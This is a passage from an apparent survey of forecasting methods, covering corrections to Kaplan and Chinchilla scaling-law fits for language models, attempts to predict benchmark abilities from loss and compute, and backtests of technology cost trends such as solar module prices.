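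This explanation was mostly wrong. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced Kaplan's result with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, then corrected one suspected cause at a time. The table gives the results on RefinedWeb, a collection of web pages.

| Correction, added to those above | Exponent for model size | Best tokens per parameter, across budgets |
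|---|---|---|
| None (Kaplan's procedure) | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the last layer | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Match the schedule to each run | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune the optimizer, with a constant learning rate | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

Matching the learning rate schedule to each run's length changed the exponent by only 0.03, and the last experiment reached 0.497 with no learning rate decay. In the range studied, the best runs were so short that Kaplan's schedule would have lowered the rate by less than 1.5%. The mismatch therefore affected large budgets as well as small ones, which is why it hardly changed the exponent.

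The way Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters had a much larger effect. They left out both the embedding (the table that turns tokens into numbers) and the last layer, which gives every token in the vocabulary a probability. Looking up a token in the table takes almost no computation, but the last layer takes a lot, and in a very small model it accounts for most of the total. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, leaving out the last layer cut the count for the smallest model from 5.2 million to 0.33 million parameters, but for the largest only from 902 million to 826 million.

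Estimated compute falls by the same factor as the parameter count, so each point moves equally far down and to the left on logarithmic axes. This direction is steeper than the true line, and the points for small models move furthest, so the line drawn through the points becomes steeper. If the true exponent were 0.50, miscounting the best runs this way would raise the slope between the smallest and largest of these models to about 0.60.

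Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attributed nearly the whole discrepancy to how parameters were counted. They used the formula fitted to DeepMind's data to generate artificial training curves for models in Kaplan's size range, and left out the embedding parameters as Kaplan had. The exponent relating optimal model size to compute came out at 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used. They also trained five real models with at most 4.6 million parameters. These gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Without embeddings, the relationship is steep for small models and settles at an exponent of about 0.5 for large ones, where embeddings are a negligible share of the total, so it is not really a power law.

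Warm-up length also distorted the results at small budgets. Kaplan's warm-up lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. At small budgets, that was at least as long as the best run should have been. A model had to read extra text to get past the warm-up, and only a smaller model could do so within the budget. The measured best size was therefore too small at small budgets and about right at large ones. Porian and colleagues fixed this by giving each model as many warm-up tokens as it had parameters.

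Optimizer tuning caused the rest of the discrepancy. With Kaplan's fixed batch of about 524,000 tokens, the best small models updated their parameters only a few hundred times, which was probably too few. More text would have allowed more updates, so the fixed batch size also made small models trained on a lot of text look better than they should have. Porian and colleagues used batches of about 41,000 tokens for their smallest model and 1.3 million for their largest, and adjusted the learning rate and another optimizer setting to match.

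Kaplan and colleagues had already adjusted their results for batch size, which lowered the exponent from 0.88 to 0.73. This explains why the two 2024 studies give different weights to the causes of the error. Pearce and Song set out to explain 0.73, while Porian and colleagues started from the larger error in the unadjusted exponent. They still disagree about the warm-up, since Pearce and Song can derive Kaplan's figure without it.

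### An error in one of Chinchilla's own fits

The Chinchilla paper also contained a mistake. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the results of 245 training runs from one of its graphs by measuring the position and colour of each point. They set aside five outliers, refitted the formula and got clearly different results.

| | Published | Refitted |
|---|---|---|
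| Floor, E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Exponent for parameters, α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| Exponent for data, β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Resulting exponent for model size | 0.454 | 0.513 |
| Best tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's budget | about 70 | about 20 |

DeepMind's fitting program averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them, which made it stop before it reached the best constants. One of the DeepMind paper's lead authors confirmed this. The early stop also explains why the published range for the model-size exponent was so narrow, at 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs. DeepMind's paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which by itself overstates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

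The main conclusion still held after the refit. The refitted exponent has a standard error of about 0.02, so it agrees with the 0.50 and 0.49 that DeepMind obtained by its other two methods. The refit also gives 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind had used for Chinchilla. But anyone who planned a run of that size from the published formula would have made the model about half as large as it should have been.

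### The allocation rule in 2025 and 2026

Recent work supports equal growth over the range that researchers have tested. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) examined how changes to the original analysis affect its findings, and confirmed them. The exponent does vary somewhat with the text. Hoffmann and colleagues got 0.53 for computer code, and Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by the Chinese company DeepSeek in which better data favoured fewer tokens per parameter.

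The rule is less certain at the scale of the largest current models. When Videau and colleagues extended the standard formula and their own to that scale, the best number of tokens per parameter differed by a factor of 100, which means a tenfold difference in model size at a fixed budget. Their formula followed the measured optima more closely, but they made those measurements at much lower compute. Hoffmann and colleagues had also seen signs of a bend in their results, which suggested that even smaller models might be best at large budgets. *Ambiguous Fits* cites a March 2026 paper by Czech and colleagues on systematic biases in Hoffmann and colleagues' parabola method.

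Lourie and colleagues found that the method of counting parameters makes little difference to how well the count predicts the loss. This need not contradict the 2024 explanations, because a count can predict the loss well and still give the wrong model size. They also found that small models need very thorough tuning, which agrees with Porian's finding.

The Chinchilla rule minimizes the loss for a given training budget but ignores the cost of using the model afterwards, which most developers must also consider. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so a developer who expects many users may prefer to train one on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. In 2024, Porian and colleagues described this practice as increasingly common. Such models are not evidence against the rule, because their developers accepted a higher loss in exchange for cheaper use.

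### Why the loss curve survived the mistake

Loss changes little near the best model size. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times that size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, Gopher's loss is only about 1.3% higher than Chinchilla's, although Gopher had four times as many parameters. A difference that small hardly shows on a loss curve, but by the same formula, a run with the best division of compute between model size and training data could have matched Gopher's loss with about half the compute.

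The flatness also makes the best size hard to measure. In the refitted formula, a model twice the best size has a loss only about 0.02 higher at one petaflop/s-day. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that random variation between otherwise identical runs is also about 0.02. A forecaster can ignore differences this small when predicting the loss, but has to measure them to find the best model size.

The loss curve also benefited from luck, because its errors largely cancelled. Porian and colleagues found that their curve of loss against compute was nearly the same before and after all the corrections. The long warm-up and poor tuning had raised the loss of small models, while leaving out the last layer had understated their compute. Together, these errors moved the points up and to the left on a graph, roughly along the falling curve. The mistakes did not cancel in the estimate of the best model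 size, because they all made it too small at small budgets.

The wrong exponent still fit the data closely. In the reproduction of Kaplan's procedure, a straight line accounted for 99.9% of the variation in the best model size, slightly more than the 99.7% after all the corrections. The exponent's 95% confidence interval was 0.82 to 0.85. Such an interval measures random scatter, so it did not capture errors from the warm-up, batch size and way of counting, which were the same in every run. More runs of the same kind would only have narrowed the interval around the wrong value.

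Kaplan's own results contained one hint that the advice was wrong. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the advice seems at first to contradict Kaplan's exponents, since loss fell faster with more text (0.095) than with more parameters (0.076). Substituting 0.095 for β and 0.076 for α in the Chinchilla calculation gives an exponent of 0.56 for model size. Kaplan and colleagues had a reason not to combine the values this way, since their data exponent came from models trained on a limited amount of text until they stopped improving, regardless of the compute used.

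To test the advice on model size, OpenAI would have had to train models of different sizes with the same, larger amount of compute and compare them. DeepMind made this comparison with two runs of 10²¹ operations each, which together used less than 1% of GPT-3's compute. The refitted formula predicts that their losses differ by only about 0.4%, so a laboratory with noisier training might have had to repeat the comparison several times.

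## Experiments that predicted abilities from loss

Chinchilla's loss was only an estimated 1% lower than Gopher's, but Chinchilla scored nearly eight points higher on MMLU. Someone who had predicted both losses to within 1% or 2%, which is good for a loss forecast, still could not have predicted which model would do better on MMLU.

A test score may depend on the few tokens that make an answer right or wrong, and those tokens have little effect on the average loss. Forecasting an ability therefore requires either a second formula that converts loss into a test score or a single formula that relates compute directly to the score.

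### GPT-4's coding score

Besides GPT-4's loss, OpenAI forecast its results on HumanEval, a test in which a model writes short Python functions. A problem's pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that succeed. OpenAI fitted the formula

−(mean of log pass rate) = αC^(−k)

to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, C, and registered its predictions before training finished. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The prediction for the third-easiest group, the only one OpenAI shows in a graph, was very accurate. The others were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

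This was an advance prediction of an ability, but a narrow one. A mean of logarithms gives a lot of weight to problems that the model seldom solves. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 1% of the time, its average pass rate is 45.5%, but the mean of the logarithms corresponds to a pass rate of 9.5%. A pass rate of zero has no finite logarithm, so OpenAI could use only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in a large number of attempts. The forecast therefore covered only skills that the small models already had to some degree.

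OpenAI also described a task, Hindsight Neglect, on which extrapolation would have predicted a change in the wrong direction. The model must judge whether a bet was a good decision when a good bet happened to lose or a bad one happened to win. Earlier models had done worse on the task as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### Abilities that appear abruptly

A year before GPT-4's release, many researchers doubted that anyone could forecast abilities in general. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They listed dozens of examples and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a test of adding, subtracting and multiplying small numbers, the scores of GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several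 orders of magnitude of compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. The scores of Google's LaMDA models followed the same pattern but rose at about 10²³, so the task alone did not determine the threshold.

Their most instructive case for a forecaster is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing when given a single example. Brown and colleagues suggested that GPT-3's design or training objective might be the cause, and proposed building a different kind of model. Google later trained PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model of much the same kind as GPT-3, and it scored well above chance. More compute was enough to improve on a flat trend that had looked like evidence of a limit.

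These graphs cannot show how sudden the jumps were, because the second-largest version of PaLM used roughly a tenth as much compute as the largest, and scores could have risen gradually in between.

### The effect of harsh scoring

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the abruptness often comes from how researchers score answers. A sum usually counts as wrong if a single digit is wrong. When the three gave credit for partly correct sequences of digits, scores rose steadily with model size instead of jumping, according to Quanta Magazine.

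Suppose a task has ten steps and a model must get all of them right. If its chance of success is the same at each step and independent of the other steps, its chance of completing the task is its accuracy per step raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per step | Success on all ten steps |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

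If a task requires ten correct steps in a row, raising accuracy per step from 50% to 70% would hardly show on a test of a hundred tasks, but raising it from 80% to 95% lifts the success rate from about 11% to about 60%. A forecaster who can measure accuracy per step can anticipate this rise, though small errors compound over the steps. Expecting 94% accuracy per step instead of 95% would lower the forecast success rate from 60% to 54%.

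Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. On six of their emergent tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved among small models whose scores were still close to random. But they considered harsh scoring an incomplete explanation, because abilities also emerged on multiple-choice tests, where an answer can't be partly right. They added that the smoother measure did not predict the scale at which the score would start to rise. A 2025 survey with a similar title, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not all. One remaining sign of discontinuity is that models that differ only in their random starting point can fall into two groups, as if some had acquired the ability and others had not.

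The reply is convincing about some of the graphs, but the harsh score is still worth forecasting, because someone who wants a program that runs or a sum that is right has little use for partial credit. The practical question is whether a forecaster can predict the smooth quantity and then convert it accurately into the harsh score.

### From compute to loss to score

Many forecasters do this in two steps. They first fit a scaling law that predicts loss from compute, using either the general loss or the loss on the test's correct answers. They then fit an S-shaped curve, the logistic function, which relates the loss L to the score:

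score = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here b is the score from guessing, a + b is the highest achievable score, L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between them, and k sets how steeply the score rises. There is good reason to use one curve for models of different sizes trained on different amounts of text. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites several studies in which such models scored about the same when they had the same loss.

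In an invented example, a test has four options per question, so b is 25%, while a is 75%, L₀ is 2.0 and k is 10. At a loss of 2.0, the score is 62.5%. If the first step overestimates the loss by 1%, the forecast falls to 58.8%. If it overestimates by 4%, which Choshen and colleagues considered about the best error typically achievable with a scaling law, the forecast falls to 48.3%. The curve is steepest at a loss of 2.0, and the same errors would hardly matter at its flat ends.

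The second step is even harder when the small models score barely above chance. Suppose their losses all lie between 2.3 and 2.5. The curve above predicts scores between 25.5% and 28.6%. A different curve, with k equal to 8 and L₀ equal to 1.925, predicts scores within about 0.3 points of these, which is too small a difference to detect with a test of a thousand questions. But at a loss of 1.9, the first curve predicts a score of 80% and the second predicts 66%. Caballero and colleagues found the same problem with sharp breaks in scaling curves.

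Hu and colleagues measured the error of the second step alone by giving the logistic curves the true loss at each later point in training. The forecasts of accuracy still missed by an average of 3.6 percentage points over 66 tests. The error was about four times as large for model families unlike those in the fit as for runs that differed only in their random seed.

The text used to measure loss also matters. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, by their scores on a question-answering test. The RedPajama models scored higher at a given loss on C4, but the C4 models scored higher when loss was measured on a collection of computer code. For models trained further after pretraining, loss on general text can be a poor guide to test performance. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy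 Metrics*, ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by their loss on web pages. The average rank correlation with the models' scores on six hard tests was 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

Patel and colleagues did better by running each model over worked solutions and recording, at each token, how closely the model agreed with the solution and how certain it was. A weighted combination of 80 such measures reached a correlation of 0.81 on tests not used to choose the weights. An existing method that measures a weighted loss on such solutions reached only 0.33, so using worked solutions was not enough by itself.

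### Wrong answers and irregular tests

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) looked for the point at which results on multiple-choice tests stop being predictable. These tests ought to be easy to forecast, because a model only has to give the correct option a higher probability than the others. The researchers tested five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and measured, for each question, how closely a model's result followed its training compute.

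The first measure was the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, this measure had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. Dividing the probability of the correct answer by the total probability of the listed options reduced the share of questions with a correlation above 0.75 to about 40%. Scoring each question as right or wrong reduced the correlations further.

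Wrong options make the score hard to predict. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 2% to 4%, but raises that of a tempting wrong answer from 1% to 6%. It now gets the question wrong, even though it gives the correct answer a higher probability than before. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting the probability of each wrong option as well. Smoother scoring doesn't solve this. The Brier score, which gives credit for probabilities instead of only the top choice, was about as hard to predict as the relative probabilities. All three researchers who made the 2023 argument about harsh scoring helped to show that it cannot account for the whole difficulty.

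These correlations are for single questions. Averaging over a whole test cancels some of the noise, but whole-test scores can be irregular too. Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tests from earlier scaling experiments and found a smooth, predictable relation between loss and score in only 18 (39%). In the rest, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat before a sudden rise.

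The same test can also fall into different categories in different experiments. On CommonsenseQA, scores went up and down with scale in one set of experiments and followed a clean curve in another, which used a different number of answer choices. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one set of experiments only because the models' losses covered too narrow a range.

### Accurate forecasts over short distances

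In December 2025, researchers at Apple reported much better results by skipping the loss altogether. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted

−log Q = A / C^α

where Q is the share of questions a model gets right and C is its training compute. For multiple-choice tests they first rescaled Q so that guessing counts as zero. They fitted this to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations, with a fixed ratio of training text to parameters, and predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Over twelve tests the average error was 2.0 percentage points. It ranged from 0.5 points on SciQ, a science test, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in words.

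On the same runs, the direct formula had an average error of 1.5 points, and two versions of the two-step method had errors of 4.4 and 4.7. Krajewski and colleagues think the second step amplifies the errors of the first. However, they found that the direct formula depends on the training data. When they trained models on C4 alone, scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance, and only eight tests rose far enough above chance for the formula to be fitted.

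Hu and colleagues got a similar error without a formula. They trained a small neural network to continue a curve of scores from its beginning, using the records of 144 training runs for models of 90 million to 1 billion parameters. Given the first fifth of a new run, the network forecast the rest with an average error of 1.99 points across the 66 tests. It also gave ranges meant to contain 80% of the outcomes, and they contained 77.6%. About nine-tenths of the improvement over logistic curves came from using the earlier scores and the rest from the losses on individual tokens, while average loss added nothing.

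Predictions have been less successful on tests in which a model must write out an answer. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) used the Pythia models, whose training compute spans about five orders of magnitude, and tested them on 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from a set of competition problems. It took the formula OpenAI had used for HumanEval, but added a floor and averaged the pass rates before taking the logarithm.

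On GSM8K, forecasts for the largest model were reliable only if the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of its compute. Even then, they missed the negative log of the pass rate by about 10%. For a model that solves 5% of problems, that error would give a forecast of 3.7% or 6.7%. The constants relating the pass rate to the probability that a model gives to a reference solution stayed stable over about five orders of magnitude. But forecasts based on this relation were no more accurate overall, and anyone using it before training a model would first have to predict that probability.

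### Why the results disagree

Forecasts can miss by just 2 points even though only 39% of tests scale predictably, partly because these numbers measure different things. Lourie, Hu and Cho counted tests whose points follow a simple curve, while Krajewski and Hu measured errors in percentage points. A test on which every model scores close to chance has no useful trend, but its scores are easy to forecast to within a few points. In Hu's experiments, always guessing the average score from the training runs missed by only 3.9 points on MMLU, compared with 2.0 for the neural network. On HellaSwag, where models choose the most likely continuation of a passage, the same guess missed by 6.6 points and the network by 0.5, which is much stronger evidence of forecasting skill.

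The researchers also chose different tests. All of Hu's were classification tasks. Krajewski's twelve were popular benchmarks, and scores on most of them rise steadily over the range of compute in question. The 46 older tests included many from BIG-bench, whose contributors were looking for tasks that models could not yet do.

How far a forecast extrapolates matters at least as much. Krajewski's largest extrapolation was less than a factor of ten, and Hu's network extrapolated a training run to at most five times the compute already observed. Both results are consistent with the finding that GSM8K forecasts become unreliable beyond a factor of about a hundred. The forecast of GPT-4's coding performance covered a factor of a thousand, but only for problems that smaller models could sometimes solve.

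Krajewski and colleagues fitted their curves only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. This is sensible for someone whose models have already passed that point. They say that reliable extrapolation begins only above some amount of compute, which differs between tests. The method leaves out the cases that Wei and colleagues called emergent, in which every model a forecaster can afford to train scores at chance. Together, the studies support forecasting a score over about a tenfold increase in compute once the score has begun to rise, but they give much less reason to trust a forecast of when the rise will begin.

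### Forecasts from models that fail the test

Researchers can get information from failing models by letting them try many times. With 10,000 attempts per problem instead of one, even weak models solve some problems, and in experiments by Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues the floor in the fitted formula disappeared. But this takes a lot of computation, and a model's chance of succeeding at least once in 10,000 attempts differs from its ordinary score.

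van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, made the test easier instead. They gave models hints of adjustable strength, for example by showing part of a worked solution or by letting a stronger model that had seen the solution influence each word. Scores rose smoothly with the strength of the hint, even for models that scored almost nothing without one. More help had much the same effect as more compute, so they fitted a single S-shaped curve to a weighted sum of the two,

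β₁ log C + β₂H + β₃

where C is compute and H is the strength of the hint. Setting H to zero then gives a forecast for a larger model without help.

The test used Delphi, a series of openly available models trained for scaling research with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ operations. On GSM8K, the models trained with fewer than 10²² operations solved 0.5% to 2% of problems, and the largest solved 25.9%. An ordinary S-shaped curve fitted to models of up to 10²² operations forecast a score 12 points too low for the largest model, which used only ten times as many operations. The hinted curve, which used hints from a stronger model, was fitted to models of at most 10²⁰ operations and was still within 3 points when extended to a thousand times as many.

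Delphi also shows how much more accurate a forecast of loss can be than a forecast of ability. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, a copy of the models' documentation, its developers had registered a prediction of the largest model's loss that was correct to within 0.2%, using 300 times less compute than the run itself. But the ordinary curve forecast only about half the true score on school mathematics.

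The hinted forecasts are backtests. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained extra copies of the smaller Delphi models with different random seeds, which reduced the average error over all their fits from 10.2 points to 3.3. Over several model families and three tests, simpler hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. This comparison left out cases where every model already scored above zero. Ordinary curves would have had more usable data in those cases, so 21 points overstates the usual error of a standard forecast. The method also requires a test with worked solutions, so someone must already have thought of the ability and written the questions.

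### Loss thresholds and unnamed abilities

Forecasters may have more success predicting the order in which abilities appear. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) reports that models of 410 million to 13 billion parameters acquired a set of skills in much the same order, even across different model families and training data. The order fits Michaud and colleagues' idea that models learn the most useful pieces first. It could help a developer judge whether a model is ahead of or behind schedule, but only on skills already in the set.

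In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described what models could do at successive losses on the company's own code. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make productive use of step-by-step reasoning. Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics came below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to resolve open mathematical problems one after another. These steps look small in terms of probability, since a loss of 0.99 means the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%.

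Pachocki wrote that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at those losses, although his company, OpenAI, had forecast GPT-4's loss accurately. He matched the abilities to the losses afterwards, and the models differed in more than their loss. According to the same post, training a model to reason step by step greatly increases its abilities without lowering its loss, so a curve from loss to ability fitted to older models would be out of date for newer ones.

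Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but says, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". The prediction gives a range of loss without identifying an ability. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin found the same fault in the strong scaling hypothesis.

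## Backtests across many technologies

Researchers who study technology costs run backtests on old records, from every possible starting year and for dozens of technologies. They use old records because they can't rerun the history of the solar panel, whereas an AI laboratory can test a scaling curve by training another model. The backtests give them the large collection of past forecasts they need to apply Reichenbach's reasoning.

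### Cost and cumulative production

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that aeroplanes became cheaper to build as factories made more of them. According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), Wright considered only how the manufacturing of a fixed design improved as workers gained experience and got better tools. Later researchers applied his formula to whole industries. In this formula, known as the experience curve or Wright's law, unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production (the total number of units ever made) doubles.

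Suppose the thousandth unit of a product costs $100 and each doubling of cumulative production cuts the unit cost by 20%. The 2,000th unit then costs $80, the 4,000th $64 and the 8,000th $51.20. The cost follows a power law with an exponent of about −0.32.

An experience curve, like a scaling law, contains no dates. But if cumulative production doubles every three years, the cost in this example falls by 20% every three years, or about 7% a year, so it declines exponentially over time. Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979. The two formulas give different forecasts only if the growth rate of production changes. If a subsidy made cumulative production double every year, the experience curve would predict a 20% fall in cost each year, while the time trend would still predict 7%.

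Annual production rarely grows this smoothly, but cumulative production does, because one bad year hardly changes the total. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) derives a formula for this effect. If production grows by about 10% a year, with typical swings of 10 percentage points, the growth rate of cumulative production swings by only about two points.

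### Six formulas compared

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected yearly costs and production for 62 technologies, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They tested six formulas. Four related cost to a single variable: time, cumulative production, cumulative production a year earlier, or annual production (a proxy for economies of scale). The other two combined cumulative production with either annual production or time.

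The formula that combined cumulative production with time fitted past data well but gave such erratic forecasts that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. Time and cumulative production usually rise together, so their effects cannot be separated in a short record. The other five formulas performed similarly. The experience curve did best, followed closely by the time trend, which did slightly worse at long range. The formula that used only annual production gave worse forecasts at short range.

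Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas, so a forecaster had much more to gain from knowing which technologies were easy to predict than from choosing the best formula.

### One distribution for all the errors

Farmer and Lafond ignored production and asked whether a forecaster could know in advance how large the errors would be. They started with 66 cost series and kept the 53 that showed a statistically significant improvement. For each forecast, they averaged only the five most recent yearly changes and extended that average up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts.

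To compare technologies as different as milk and transistors, Farmer and Lafond divided each forecast error by the technology's estimated volatility and by the growth in error that their formula predicts for a forecast that far ahead. If technologies differ only in their drift and volatility, all the rescaled errors should follow a single Student t distribution. The errors followed it fairly closely, but only with the carry-over from one year's shock to the next set at 0.63. The data ruled out 0.25, the average that Farmer and Lafond estimated from the series themselves. At 0.63, chance alone would produce a mismatch as large as the observed one 16% to 21% of the time, so the data were consistent with the model.

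They had chosen 0.63 to match the size of these same errors, so the backtest did not independently confirm the width of the distribution. Still, a single adjustable number could easily have failed to match the errors at 20 different distances. At longer distances, costs also tended to fall more slowly than forecast. This bias was not significant up to 11 years ahead, and the evidence beyond that comes from fewer technologies.

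The best evidence that the trends were stable came from varying the amount of past data used in the forecasts. When Farmer and Lafond lengthened the window from 4 yearly changes to 16, the errors shrank about as much as expected if the drift is constant. If the drift had often changed, the older data would have made the forecasts less accurate.

The evidence is less broad than the number of forecasts makes it look, because a long series allows many overlapping forecasts. Judging by the lengths of the series, a 79-year record for American milk supplied 1,270 of the 6,391 forecasts, and the six longest records supplied 55%. Only nine technologies had enough data for a forecast 20 years ahead, and milk accounted for 54 of the 121 forecasts at that range. Farmer and Lafond allowed for the overlap by simulating datasets with the same structure. They also report that giving every technology equal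 weight did not change the results qualitatively.

### Knowing future production hardly helps

Lafond and colleagues ran the same kind of backtest on experience curves, using 51 of the 53 technologies. They left out DNA sequencing, for which they had no production data, and electric ranges, whose production had not grown. They gave the experience curve a large advantage by supplying the true future production, which a real forecaster would also have to predict.

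Even so, the experience curve was only slightly more accurate than the time trend. When one method missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction by a similar amount. Their formula for the smoothness of cumulative production implies that the experience curve can do much better only if the growth of cumulative production fluctuates a lot, and in most of these series it barely did.

The near-tie therefore doesn't settle whether making more of a product causes its cost to fall. Lower prices also lead people to buy more, which would produce the same pattern. Lafond and colleagues cite evidence on both sides, including an earlier study by Stephan Alberth in which experience curves were far more accurate than time trends. A study by Christopher Magee and others measured experience by patents and found that costs fell exponentially even where patents had not grown exponentially.

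For the same reason, a steady trend in AI progress over time does not show that growing compute is driving it.

### Solar modules, coal and nuclear power

Nuclear power and solar cells both came into practical use in the late 1950s. A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 money, and $0.82 by 2013. Farmer and Lafond compare this with American nuclear electricity, whose cost roughly doubled or tripled over the period they show, and with coal, whose price has stayed within a factor of about three for 150 years with no clear trend. The solar figure is for equipment, the coal figure is for fuel and the nuclear figure is for electricity, but these differences can't explain why the trends are so far apart.

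A forecaster in 1980 who expected all new sources of electricity to get cheaper would have been right about solar but wrong about nuclear power. Each technology's own cost history was a better guide to its future costs than its category.

Among the 53 improving technologies, those that improved faster were also more volatile. The fitted volatility equals 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly fall in log cost. A technology whose log cost falls by 0.10 a year would typically have a volatility of about 0.10, and one whose log cost falls by 0.50 a year would have a volatility of 0.40. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this in advance. They suggest that investors may be trading risk against return, or that rapid improvement amplifies fluctuations.

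The selection of series probably explains part of the pattern. American corn, with a drift of −0.02 and a volatility of 0.17, failed the test for significant improvement, as most slow and erratic series would. But the test would not have removed technologies that improved quickly and steadily, so it does not explain why there were hardly any of those.

### The solar forecast and what happened

Farmer and Lafond forecast that solar modules, which cost $0.82 a watt in 2013, would continue to get about 10% cheaper each year. They gave a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Their formula gives a central forecast of $0.22 a watt for 2026 in 2013 dollars, with a 95% range from $0.04 to about $1.20.

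PV Tech's *PERC module prices up 20% in the US* (2026) reports an average US price of just over $0.28 in February 2026, or about $0.20 after adjusting for roughly 40% inflation. This is very close to the central forecast, while a forecast of no change would have been wrong by a factor of four.

The agreement is partly luck, because the American price also reflects trade policy. Mercom India's *US Median Solar Module Prices Rose 14% Between January and November* (2025) attributes that year's rise to rapid policy changes. European prices have been far lower. During a clearance of unsold stock, according to PV Tech's *pv.index*, the cheapest offers were nearly €0.05 a watt, or about $0.04 in 2013 money, which is around the bottom of the 95% range. The choice of market matters, and the standard price history combines more than one. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025)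 joins Farmer and Lafond's figures for 2004 to 2009 to European benchmark prices from 2010.

An earlier forecast of the cost of solar electricity was somewhat too optimistic. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from household systems would cost 6 cents a kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. At a steady rate of decline between those years, the cost in 2025 would be about 3.5 cents. They put the cost for large plants at two-thirds of the household cost, or about 2.3 cents in 2025. Dardour and Zamora (2026), in a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency, give 4.4 cents for large plants in 2025, or about 3 cents after adjusting for inflation since 2009. They also report that costs have begun to stabilise after a decade of steep declines, and they expect slower declines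 up to 2035.

### Forecasting the cost of an energy transition

Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) made the most ambitious use of these methods in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*. They applied Lafond's version of the experience curve to solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water. For oil, coal and gas, they used a model in which prices fluctuate around a constant level. They then simulated the total cost of the world's energy system up to 2070 under several scenarios.

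In their fast scenario, the world stops using fossil fuels by around 2050. They estimated about an 80% chance that this would cost less than keeping the present system, even without counting damage from climate change. The expected saving was about $12 trillion if they discounted future costs at 1.4% a year, and $5 trillion at 5%.

Way and colleagues chose growth rates for solar farms and batteries rather than forecasting them, and predicted costs from those rates. In their model, building faster saves money partly because production makes the equipment cheaper. The backtests cannot show that production has this effect, so Way and colleagues repeated the calculation with costs that fall over time regardless of production, and reached similar conclusions.

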